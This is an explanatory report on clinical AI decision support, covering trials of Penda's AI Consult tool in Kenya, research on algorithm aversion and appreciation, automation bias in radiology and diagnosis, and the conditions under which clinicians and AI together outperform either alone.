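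Penda then rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically. Each time a clinician finishes an important part of the patient's record, the program sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can choose to read. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can still leave the decision unchanged.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box prompting her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Through her stethoscope she heard a sound that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The tool drew her attention to something she says she would have missed, though it did not diagnose the defect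 itself.

Penda developed the tool with the clinicians who would use it, an approach known as participatory design. Many of the resulting changes concerned timing and interruptions, not medical knowledge:

- Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda moved the check earlier.
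- Early versions showed nothing when the model found no problem. Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green mark.
- The model issued too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history. Penda relaxed the threshold because meeting it would have changed the clinicians' work too much.
- Staff who watched clinicians at work discovered that responses were arriving too late, which earlier testing had not revealed. Engineers reduced the average delay to less than three seconds.

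Clinicians also had to adapt to the tool. Some were used to writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. It also appointed enthusiastic colleagues to encourage the others, and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. Clinicians could still overrule AI Consult, but doing so could lower their ranking, which is a milder form of the double bind that Woods described.

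Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had effectively randomised its clinicians, giving 57 access to AI Consult while 49 worked without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking a history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. This amounts to one fewer diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in about every 14.

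During the first month, before Penda began coaching, the reductions were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and neither was statistically significant. At the start, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians without it, whose alerts were hidden. The rate later fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. Workflow and encouragement seem to have mattered a lot. But Penda also made the program faster and changed its thresholds in the same period, so the study can't separate the effect of better design from that of coaching.

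Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care, because the raters judged written records and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes in response to its prompts. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the calls.

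OpenAI funded the study, helped with the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several authors worked for OpenAI and others for Penda. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, which limits how far these interests could have affected the ratings, but the study still needed an independent test.

### Did patients benefit?

A partly different group of researchers, including some from Penda, ran another trial from April to July 2025. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, unplanned emergency care, and death. WEMU reports that the health organisation PATH sponsored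 the trial and the Gates Foundation funded it.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult.

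The trial could not have detected a small benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for a tool that only comments on a clinician's decisions. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have used AI Consult before and remembered what they learned from it, which would make the groups more alike.

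The trial did support the earlier finding about the quality of decisions. In 2,000 visits reviewed by six Kenyan family physicians, clinicians with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. However, the researchers found no difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly.

Users still had trouble judging the advice, and an alert could fail to change a bad decision even when it arrived at the right time and commented on the user's own plan. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so its results probably reflect ordinary use better than those from the period of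 coaching and rankings.

### When a plain answer may be better

These designs usually require more work from the user, which can take time. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, a difference that would add up over a full day of patients. But the later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may depend on how the clinic uses the tool and how hard it presses clinicians to resolve alerts.

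Users may also prefer a plain answer. In experiments on cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see a recommendation, participants relied less on wrong advice but liked these versions least. Tim Miller expects evaluative AI to meet similar resistance because it is unlikely to reduce mental effort as much as a recommendation does. When he described Bluster, who gives plain answers, and Prudence to more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster, but the audience was choosing between imaginary friends and had no decision to make.

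The most serious objection to withholding the model's answer applies when the model is much more accurate than the physician. Suppose a model diagnoses 90 of 100 lesions correctly, a physician alone gets 75 right, and a physician who sees only the evidence gets 82. Withholding the answer then causes eight more wrong diagnoses than always following it would. It may be hard to justify those errors to patients as a way of preserving the physician's skill or sense of control.

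However, physicians do not always follow a model, and if they reject many of its correct answers, showing them the answer may achieve little more than showing them the evidence. A model that does well on written cases may also do worse in a clinic, where somebody first has to notice the relevant facts. The argument for withholding the answer is therefore strongest when the user has information the model lacks and can recognise its mistakes.

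Miller thinks evaluative AI suits infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers. A hospital could also use one design that gives plain answers to routine calculations and another that critiques difficult diagnoses.

The effect on users' skill could eventually matter more than a small difference in accuracy, but there is little evidence about it yet. In the first Penda study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult and barely changed among those without it. The clinicians with AI Consult may have learned to avoid mistakes, or just what to write to avoid an alert. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such a tool could still erode clinicians' skills, and neither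 study was long enough to test this.

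## Do users trust these systems too little?

In the later Penda trial, clinicians sometimes disregarded red alerts that reviewers considered appropriate. They may have distrusted AI Consult, but some may have been short of time, and others may have known something about the patient that was missing from the notes. We therefore can't infer how much they trusted the alerts from whether they followed them.

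Users' reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it. A physician can trust a program but never open it because it is slow. She can also distrust a program but follow it because her hospital reviews every override, as LDS Hospital did with blood orders.

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph with a system's actual trustworthiness, or how much trust it deserves, on the horizontal axis and users' perception of it on the vertical axis. The two match on the diagonal. Users below the diagonal trust the system too little and may abandon a useful tool, while those above it trust the system too much and may follow its mistakes. However, the vertical axis combines belief with reliance, so a physician who believes in a system but never uses it has no clear place on the graph.

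### What users say and what they do

Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust*, asked 47 intensive care physicians in Israel to consider three patients who might have bacteria in their blood. A simulated machine-learning system gave an accurate prediction for each patient. One group of physicians saw the measurements they would normally use. A second group saw the ten values that most influenced the algorithm's predictions, though physicians rarely use them. A third group saw the usual measurements but had to type in the current values themselves.

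In a questionnaire afterwards, physicians who had seen the usual measurements reported more trust, although the difference was only borderline significant. The interface version made no detectable difference to how often physicians agreed with the prediction. Each group had only about 16 physicians and three cases, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on behaviour. Still, a hospital that chose between these interfaces by questionnaire might have expected a change in decisions that the experiment did not detect.

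A pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, also found a mismatch between trust and behaviour. The researchers recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel. Each participant read 21 invented cases, each with an AI recommendation. For each case, they accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

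On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones, even before they got any feedback. They still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748), although one of the three trust questions asked how likely they were to act on the recommendation. They rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680), counting missing answers as rejections. Nurses do not usually make such diagnoses alone, so some may have accepted a doubtful answer because they had no better one.

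### People who had seen the algorithm's mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments on why people reject an algorithm that is better than the alternative. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' test scores, interview ratings and other data, and predicted, as a percentile, how successful each applicant had been compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

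The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result earned $1.

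Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, the 741 people who saw both the model's forecasts and a person's were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them (83%) had seen it do better than the person.

Choosing their own forecasts over the model's cost participants money. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, and the participants' own would have earned $1.38, about 22% less. In two other experiments, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and relying on their own rankings cut their expected bonus from about 49 cents to about 30.

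Dietvorst and colleagues traced the effect largely to a loss of confidence in the model. On a five-point scale, average confidence in it was 3.04 among people who had skipped the practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Unrealistic expectations may have been part of the problem. In the largest experiment, people who had skipped the practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but its actual rate was 6 in 50.

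The participants' disappointment is understandable, since a bonus of $1.78 means the model came within 5 percentiles fewer than two times in ten. They had good reason to think the model was often wrong, but no good reason to think they would do better without it.

### People who had not seen any mistakes

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers calculated the weight each participant gave to the advice:

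weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first guesses 140 pounds, is advised 160 and changes the answer to 150, they have moved halfway toward the advice, which is a weight of 50%. In each of the three experiments below, all participants received the same advice for a given question, and only the description of its source differed.

| Task | Average weight on "human" advice | Average weight on "algorithmic" advice |
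|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 30% | 45% |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 21% | 37% |
| Predict how much one person would like another as a date | 26% | 38% |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average the researchers predicted the opposite, that people would give more weight to human advice.

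Even these participants relied on algorithms too little. In another experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people, while the human advice came from one person chosen at random. Logg and colleagues calculated that participants should have moved their estimates all the way to the algorithm's answer and halfway to the person's. They moved 34% of the way to the algorithm's answer and 24% of the way to the person's. People can therefore prefer an algorithm to another person and still lose accuracy by giving too much weight to their own first guess.

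### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The biggest difference between the two sets of studies is whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model's forecasts either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. Logg and colleagues' own participants had not seen any results either, so the two sets of findings are compatible. But trust does not always fall steadily as errors accumulate. Choudhury and colleagues used two sets of cases, each with 11 wrong recommendations, and trust declined as participants worked through the cases in only one set.

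Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's forecast, but only 66% chose it over their own. The second comparison is closer to decision support, because a physician or manager usually weighs the system's advice against their own judgement.

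Experts may be less willing than the public to use algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same questions and advice to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in American national security. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. However, the accuracy comparison used only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was poor, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened.

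The type of task probably matters too. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. In another, people who imagined being patients were more likely to follow a recommendation to have an operation if it came from a doctor rather than a computer. But the dating experiment shows that a subjective topic doesn't always put people off algorithms. Its participants were predicting someone else's reaction, which has a right answer, rather than choosing for themselves.

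More recent research does not show a general preference for humans or algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports preliminary findings that people choosing between the two in a range of settings were about equally divided. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

### Do professionals distrust these systems?

Professionals often don't use the decision support available to them. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review of clinical studies in which practitioners used the system on average in only 34.2% of the events where they could have. Slow software or an awkward interface, rather than distrust, could explain some of this low use.

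Interviews and surveys give a better idea of what health workers believe. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies published since 2020. Health workers wanted reliable systems that they could understand and that fitted their work. They also wanted training, evidence that the system worked in different clinical settings, and control over the final decision. Many worried about legal liability and fairness.

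But 16 of the 27 studies were purely qualitative, and several had small samples. In one of them, ten clinicians told interviewers that their trust in a system for choosing depression treatments depended on whether other clinicians used it, whether randomised trials had validated it and how much training they had received. Such answers help developers see what might be wrong, but they can't show that fixing it would change what clinicians do.

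In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 cases, first alone and then with AI advice. Average accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%. According to Choudhury and colleagues' summary of the study, the dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice but mostly kept to their own judgement.

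This caution seems to have made them less accurate than they could have been. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 7, for an average gain of about 1 point. These figures imply that roughly four-fifths of the advice was correct, since 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1. A dermatologist who copied every answer would therefore have scored about 80%. This is only an estimate because the figures are rounded, and a real patient offers information that an online test does not.

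Dermatologists may nevertheless be using AI more. In a survey reported in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026), 61% of participants said they used it in clinical practice. The figures in earlier surveys were 15% in 2020 and 43% in 2025. Different people answered each survey, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Younger participants in the latest survey were more sceptical, which makes it doubtful that distrust will disappear as older physicians retire.

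Evidence from business is similar. ESSEC Knowledge's *Using Feedback to Build Trust* states that systems for setting retail prices can greatly outperform human managers, yet only 5–6% of retail companies use them. It gives no source for the figure, which may be well out of date because the research it describes dates from 2009. Some companies could also have rejected these systems because of cost rather than distrust. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting and those that did made fewer errors. Firms that use algorithms may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

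Managers and their staff can disagree about the same system. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes Christin's research on criminal justice and web journalism, in which managers praised the algorithms they had introduced, while employees avoided them as much as possible and relied on their own judgement. Adensamer and colleagues note that employees usually have no say in whether their employer adopts such a system but remain responsible for the decisions they make with it, which is close to Woods's double bind. An employee may therefore have reason to avoid a system even if she thinks it is accurate.

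### Letting users adjust the output

People may accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can change its answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports three experiments in which people made forecasts for money and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. More people were willing to use the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

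If users can adjust a forecast by at most 5 points, they can add at most 5 points of error to it. That could be an acceptable risk if they would otherwise ignore a much better algorithm. The method suits numbers such as prices, doses or expected sales. It is harder to apply to a diagnosis such as melanoma, which has no numerical value to adjust.

Tun and colleagues similarly found that health workers wanted control, but this included the final decision, which gives them much more freedom than a small adjustment does. A physician who can replace any recommendation may lose most of the accuracy that the limit on adjustments was meant to protect.

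### Feedback on the user's own judgement

In 2009 Kayande, De Bruyn and colleagues tested whether people would value a system more if their own reasoning came closer to the system's logic. According to ESSEC Knowledge, participants, some of them charity marketing managers, had to find the most promising donors in a database of 200,000 fictional people. They rated the same 20 donors from 0 to 100 ten times, and each time the system predicted how much money a campaign based on those ratings would raise.

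Some participants also learned how much a perfect set of ratings would have raised, which gave them a reason to improve. Others learned which factors they were weighting too heavily or too lightly, such as a donor's age or the date of the last gift. Another group received both. Everyone then rated 20 new donors, to test whether they had learned or had only adjusted their answers to the first set.

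Only the combination of the revenue figure and the corrections led to lasting learning, and people who had learned more thought better of the system. Participants who saw only the revenue figure knew that they could do better but not how, and those who saw only the corrections could follow instructions without understanding them.

The feedback corrected the user's model but not the system's. This was reasonable in the experiment because a formula determined how attractive each donor was, so the system was right by definition. In a hospital or a shop, a disagreement may mean that the system is wrong, and the same feedback could then teach users the system's mistakes. A safer design would also let experienced users report errors and have developers check those reports against actual outcomes. The experiment measured what participants thought of the system, so it is weaker evidence that they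 would rely on it in their own jobs.

### A visible track record

Showing users how well the system has performed may help. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed experiments by Longoni and colleagues, who had claimed that people always prefer a human medical provider. It found this preference only when the human and the AI had equally good records. People clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better.

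This seems to contradict the 2015 experiments, in which people watched a model do better than they did and still turned away from it. One possible reason is that those participants saw the model's errors one at a time and had to work out for themselves which forecaster was better on average, whereas a stated record shows this directly. Another possible reason is that Longoni's participants, unlike those in 2015, were not giving up their own judgement in favour of the AI's. An experiment would have to vary these two factors separately to show whether either explains the difference.

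A useful record of a system's accuracy would include the accuracy of the people making the same decisions. A physician who learns that a system misses 10% of cancers may reject it, but might accept it if she also knew that her department misses 20%. Including the system's errors would also give new users more realistic expectations.

### Local validation and training

A system that performs very well at one hospital may not do so at another, just as MYCIN's drug statistics might not have applied everywhere. A hospital can check this through local validation, which means testing the system on its own patients before staff depend on it. For example, the hospital could run the system without showing its advice to staff, then compare its predictions with what later happened.

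Tun and colleagues found that validation and training mattered to health workers, but their review mainly summarizes opinions and does not establish how much either would change reliance. Local validation can also reveal a bad system. If the program does poorly on the hospital's own patients, the staff will rightly trust it less.

Training can teach users what a system does well and where it fails. Coaching may have helped at the Penda clinics, although its effect is hard to separate from the other changes there. Training that only urges people to accept advice could lead to automation bias. Developers also hope to earn trust by having the system explain each recommendation, but an explanation can persuade users even when the recommendation is wrong.

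### When distrust is justified

These remedies are useful only if people should rely on the system more than they do. This was probably true of the dermatologists in Küper's study, because the advice seems to have been more accurate than their own judgement. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, the system was wrong in 11 of 21 cases, and the nurses and physicians would have done better to reject more of its advice. A researcher who counted only how often people followed the system would have wrongly rated the nurses and physicians above the dermatologists.

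The same applies to the earlier example of 1,000 patients, in which about one alert in six is correct. A physician who expects each alert to be false is judging the system accurately, even if she still has to check them because the disease is dangerous. Persuading her that the alerts are usually right would make her judgement worse. Her distrust would be a shortcoming only if the alerts were correct more often than she believed.

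## When do users follow bad advice, and what reduces it?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance in which a person can distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on that distinction. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, as when a physician accepts every alert and acts on the false ones. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when she expects every alert to be false and ignores the few that are correct. To avoid both errors, she has to judge each alert individually.

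Automation bias is a form of over-reliance in which people follow automated advice, or fail to act because the system gave none, even though other evidence shows the system is wrong. It is the opposite mistake to algorithm aversion, but the same person can make both on the same day.

### How well must the user judge the advice?

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance with two rates if users answer before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The first rate, a, is the share of correct advice that users adopt when their first answer was wrong. The second, b, is the share of wrong advice that they reject when their first answer was right.

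Suppose a physician and an AI system judge the same 100 cases separately, and she then sees its answers and makes the final decisions.

| First answers | Cases | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 20a |
| Only the physician right | 10 | 10b |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 |

The system alone gets 80 cases right and the physician alone gets 70. Both are right in 60 cases, only the system is right in 20, and only the physician is right in 10. If she adopts 15 of the system's 20 good corrections (a = 0.75) and keeps 4 of her own 10 good answers (b = 0.4), the pair gets 60 + 15 + 4 = 79 cases right. With the advice, she gets nine more cases right than she would alone, but one fewer than the system would alone.

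The pair beats the system only if

60 + 20a + 10b > 80,

which simplifies to

b > 2(1 − a).

The 2 appears because only the system is right in twice as many cases as only she is. If a is 0.75, she would have to reject more than half of the wrong advice for the pair to beat the system. If a is 0.5 or less, the pair can't beat the system even if she rejects all the wrong advice.

A physician who copied every answer would have a = 1 and b = 0, and would get 80 cases right, one more than the physician who used her judgement. People who always follow a good system can score well without knowing when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis therefore distinguish appropriate reliance from accuracy.

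These sums assume that the physician keeps any answer the system agrees with. People usually do, but not always.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists also saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

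| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. We can't calculate b from these figures, because they don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but not how often this happens in a real screening programme.

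A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 with and without the AI.

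Experience gave less protection in a Swedish study by Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. The researchers showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care physicians and medical students, who chose between a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities from a fictitious AI system. These probabilities favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

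On those three photographs, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. Students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17%, and that of physicians with at least 11 years of experience fell from 56% to 36%. The experienced physicians still did best and lost a smaller proportion of their correct answers, but their accuracy fell by slightly more percentage points. Participants were no less confident in their answers after the wrong advice than before it.

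A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large. Readers may search an image less carefully when the AI has not marked it.

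In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice when a case is uncertain.

Sánchez suggests that users resist bad advice better when they can check it easily. If a system marks a spot on an image, the radiologist can look there, whereas checking a whole diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one. This could partly explain the results of Dratsch and colleagues, who showed radiologists a category but no location. It fits the aneurysm study less well, because the AI there marked a location and still misled inexperienced readers; looking at a marked spot only helps someone who knows what a harmless one looks like.

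### Physicians given a language model's errors

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make errors harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

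Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. Twenty-two physicians received unaltered recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored each answer's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from.

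The group offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the group offered advice with errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

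The errors clearly did harm compared with good advice. But no group worked without the model, so the trial can't show whether physicians who received three errors in six cases did worse than they would have alone.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare very different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. Conventionally, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

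People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The example of 79 correct cases for the physician and system together, compared with 70 for the physician alone and 80 for the system alone, is therefore fairly typical. The first result may be somewhat too favourable, because the researchers found signs that journals preferred to publish studies in which AI helped people. They found no such signs for the second result.

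People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
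| Classify images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong, which means they have a higher b in the terms used above. People who can barely identify a fake review have little basis for overruling a system that is better at it. This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

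The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and most decision support involves this kind of task. They seemed to gain when people created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19), but this gain was not statistically significant on its own, and only about 10% of the results came from such tasks.

These experiments are old for this field. The researchers included only studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so almost none of the participants could have used a model of that generation. Newer systems can discuss a case and respond to objections, which could help users find errors. They are also more capable, so more tasks now fall into the group where human-AI combinations did worst. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored slightly but not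 significantly below the model alone, which loosely fits the older pattern.

### When the pair beats both of its members

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives general conditions under which a user and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy. If users keep every answer on which they and the AI agree, they must overrule the AI correctly more often than wrongly, and they must also switch to its answer correctly more often than wrongly.

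The physician in the example meets the second condition, with 15 good switches and 6 bad ones. She fails the first because she overrules the system correctly 4 times and wrongly 5 times, so the pair gets one fewer case right than the system would alone. The formula b > 2(1 − a) is the first condition applied to her 100 cases. When the AI is the stronger member of the pair, meeting the first condition guarantees the second.

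Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The values of a and b below are calculated from the counts they published.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
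| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colonoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

In the first four studies, the AI was better than the clinicians, and clinicians working with the AI did worse than the AI alone. In the last three, the clinicians were at least slightly better than the AI, and the two together did better than either alone. This agrees with the meta-analysis.

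Campagner and colleagues call the failure in the first four studies a "dominance trap", and warn that people who rely too much on a strong AI stop correcting it. By their own counts, though, users in all four studies lost more correct diagnoses by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. In the knee study, clinicians abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice in only 21 readings, but kept a wrong answer against correct advice in 238. They overruled the AI often, and were wrong more often than right when they did.

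This shows that automation bias isn't always the main reason a pair underperforms. It doesn't contradict the mammogram experiments, where researchers deliberately made the advice convincing from the start and wrong in 30% of the later cases. The clinicians in these seven studies had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. All four failures involved simulated AI, so clinicians might have treated a real system differently.

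The assumption that people keep an answer the AI shares did not hold in the X-ray study. Clinicians changed 16 shared diagnoses from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The pair still gained about 9 percentage points because the clinicians resolved their disagreements with the AI well. Campagner and colleagues extended their conditions to cover such cases by requiring that, in each kind of disagreement, good decisions outnumber bad ones by more than the net loss from changing shared answers.

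### Making users think first

Cognitive forcing can mean asking users for their own answer first or making them wait. It made people rely less on wrong advice in the experiments mentioned earlier, including those by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021.

Relying less on wrong advice does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose cognitive forcing raises the physician's b from 0.4 to 0.6 but makes her more attached to her own answers, so a falls from 0.75 to 0.6. The pair then gets 60 + 12 + 6 = 78 cases right, one fewer than before. In this example, lowering a by a given amount loses twice as many correct cases as raising b by the same amount adds.

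The seven clinical studies suggest that clinicians may reject good advice if they have to answer before seeing it. All seven asked for the clinician's answer first, and in five of them clinicians adopted less than half of the good advice. None had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, however, so the order may not be the cause. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found that physicians who answered first scored no better than those who saw the model's analysis first.

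Cognitive forcing makes more sense when the user is about as good as the system, or when following bad advice does much more damage than ignoring good advice. Campagner and colleagues recommend slowing users down partly to protect their expertise from decay. They also suggest that a system could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong.

### Showing how confident the system is

In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The last suggestion could worsen the double bind that Woods described.

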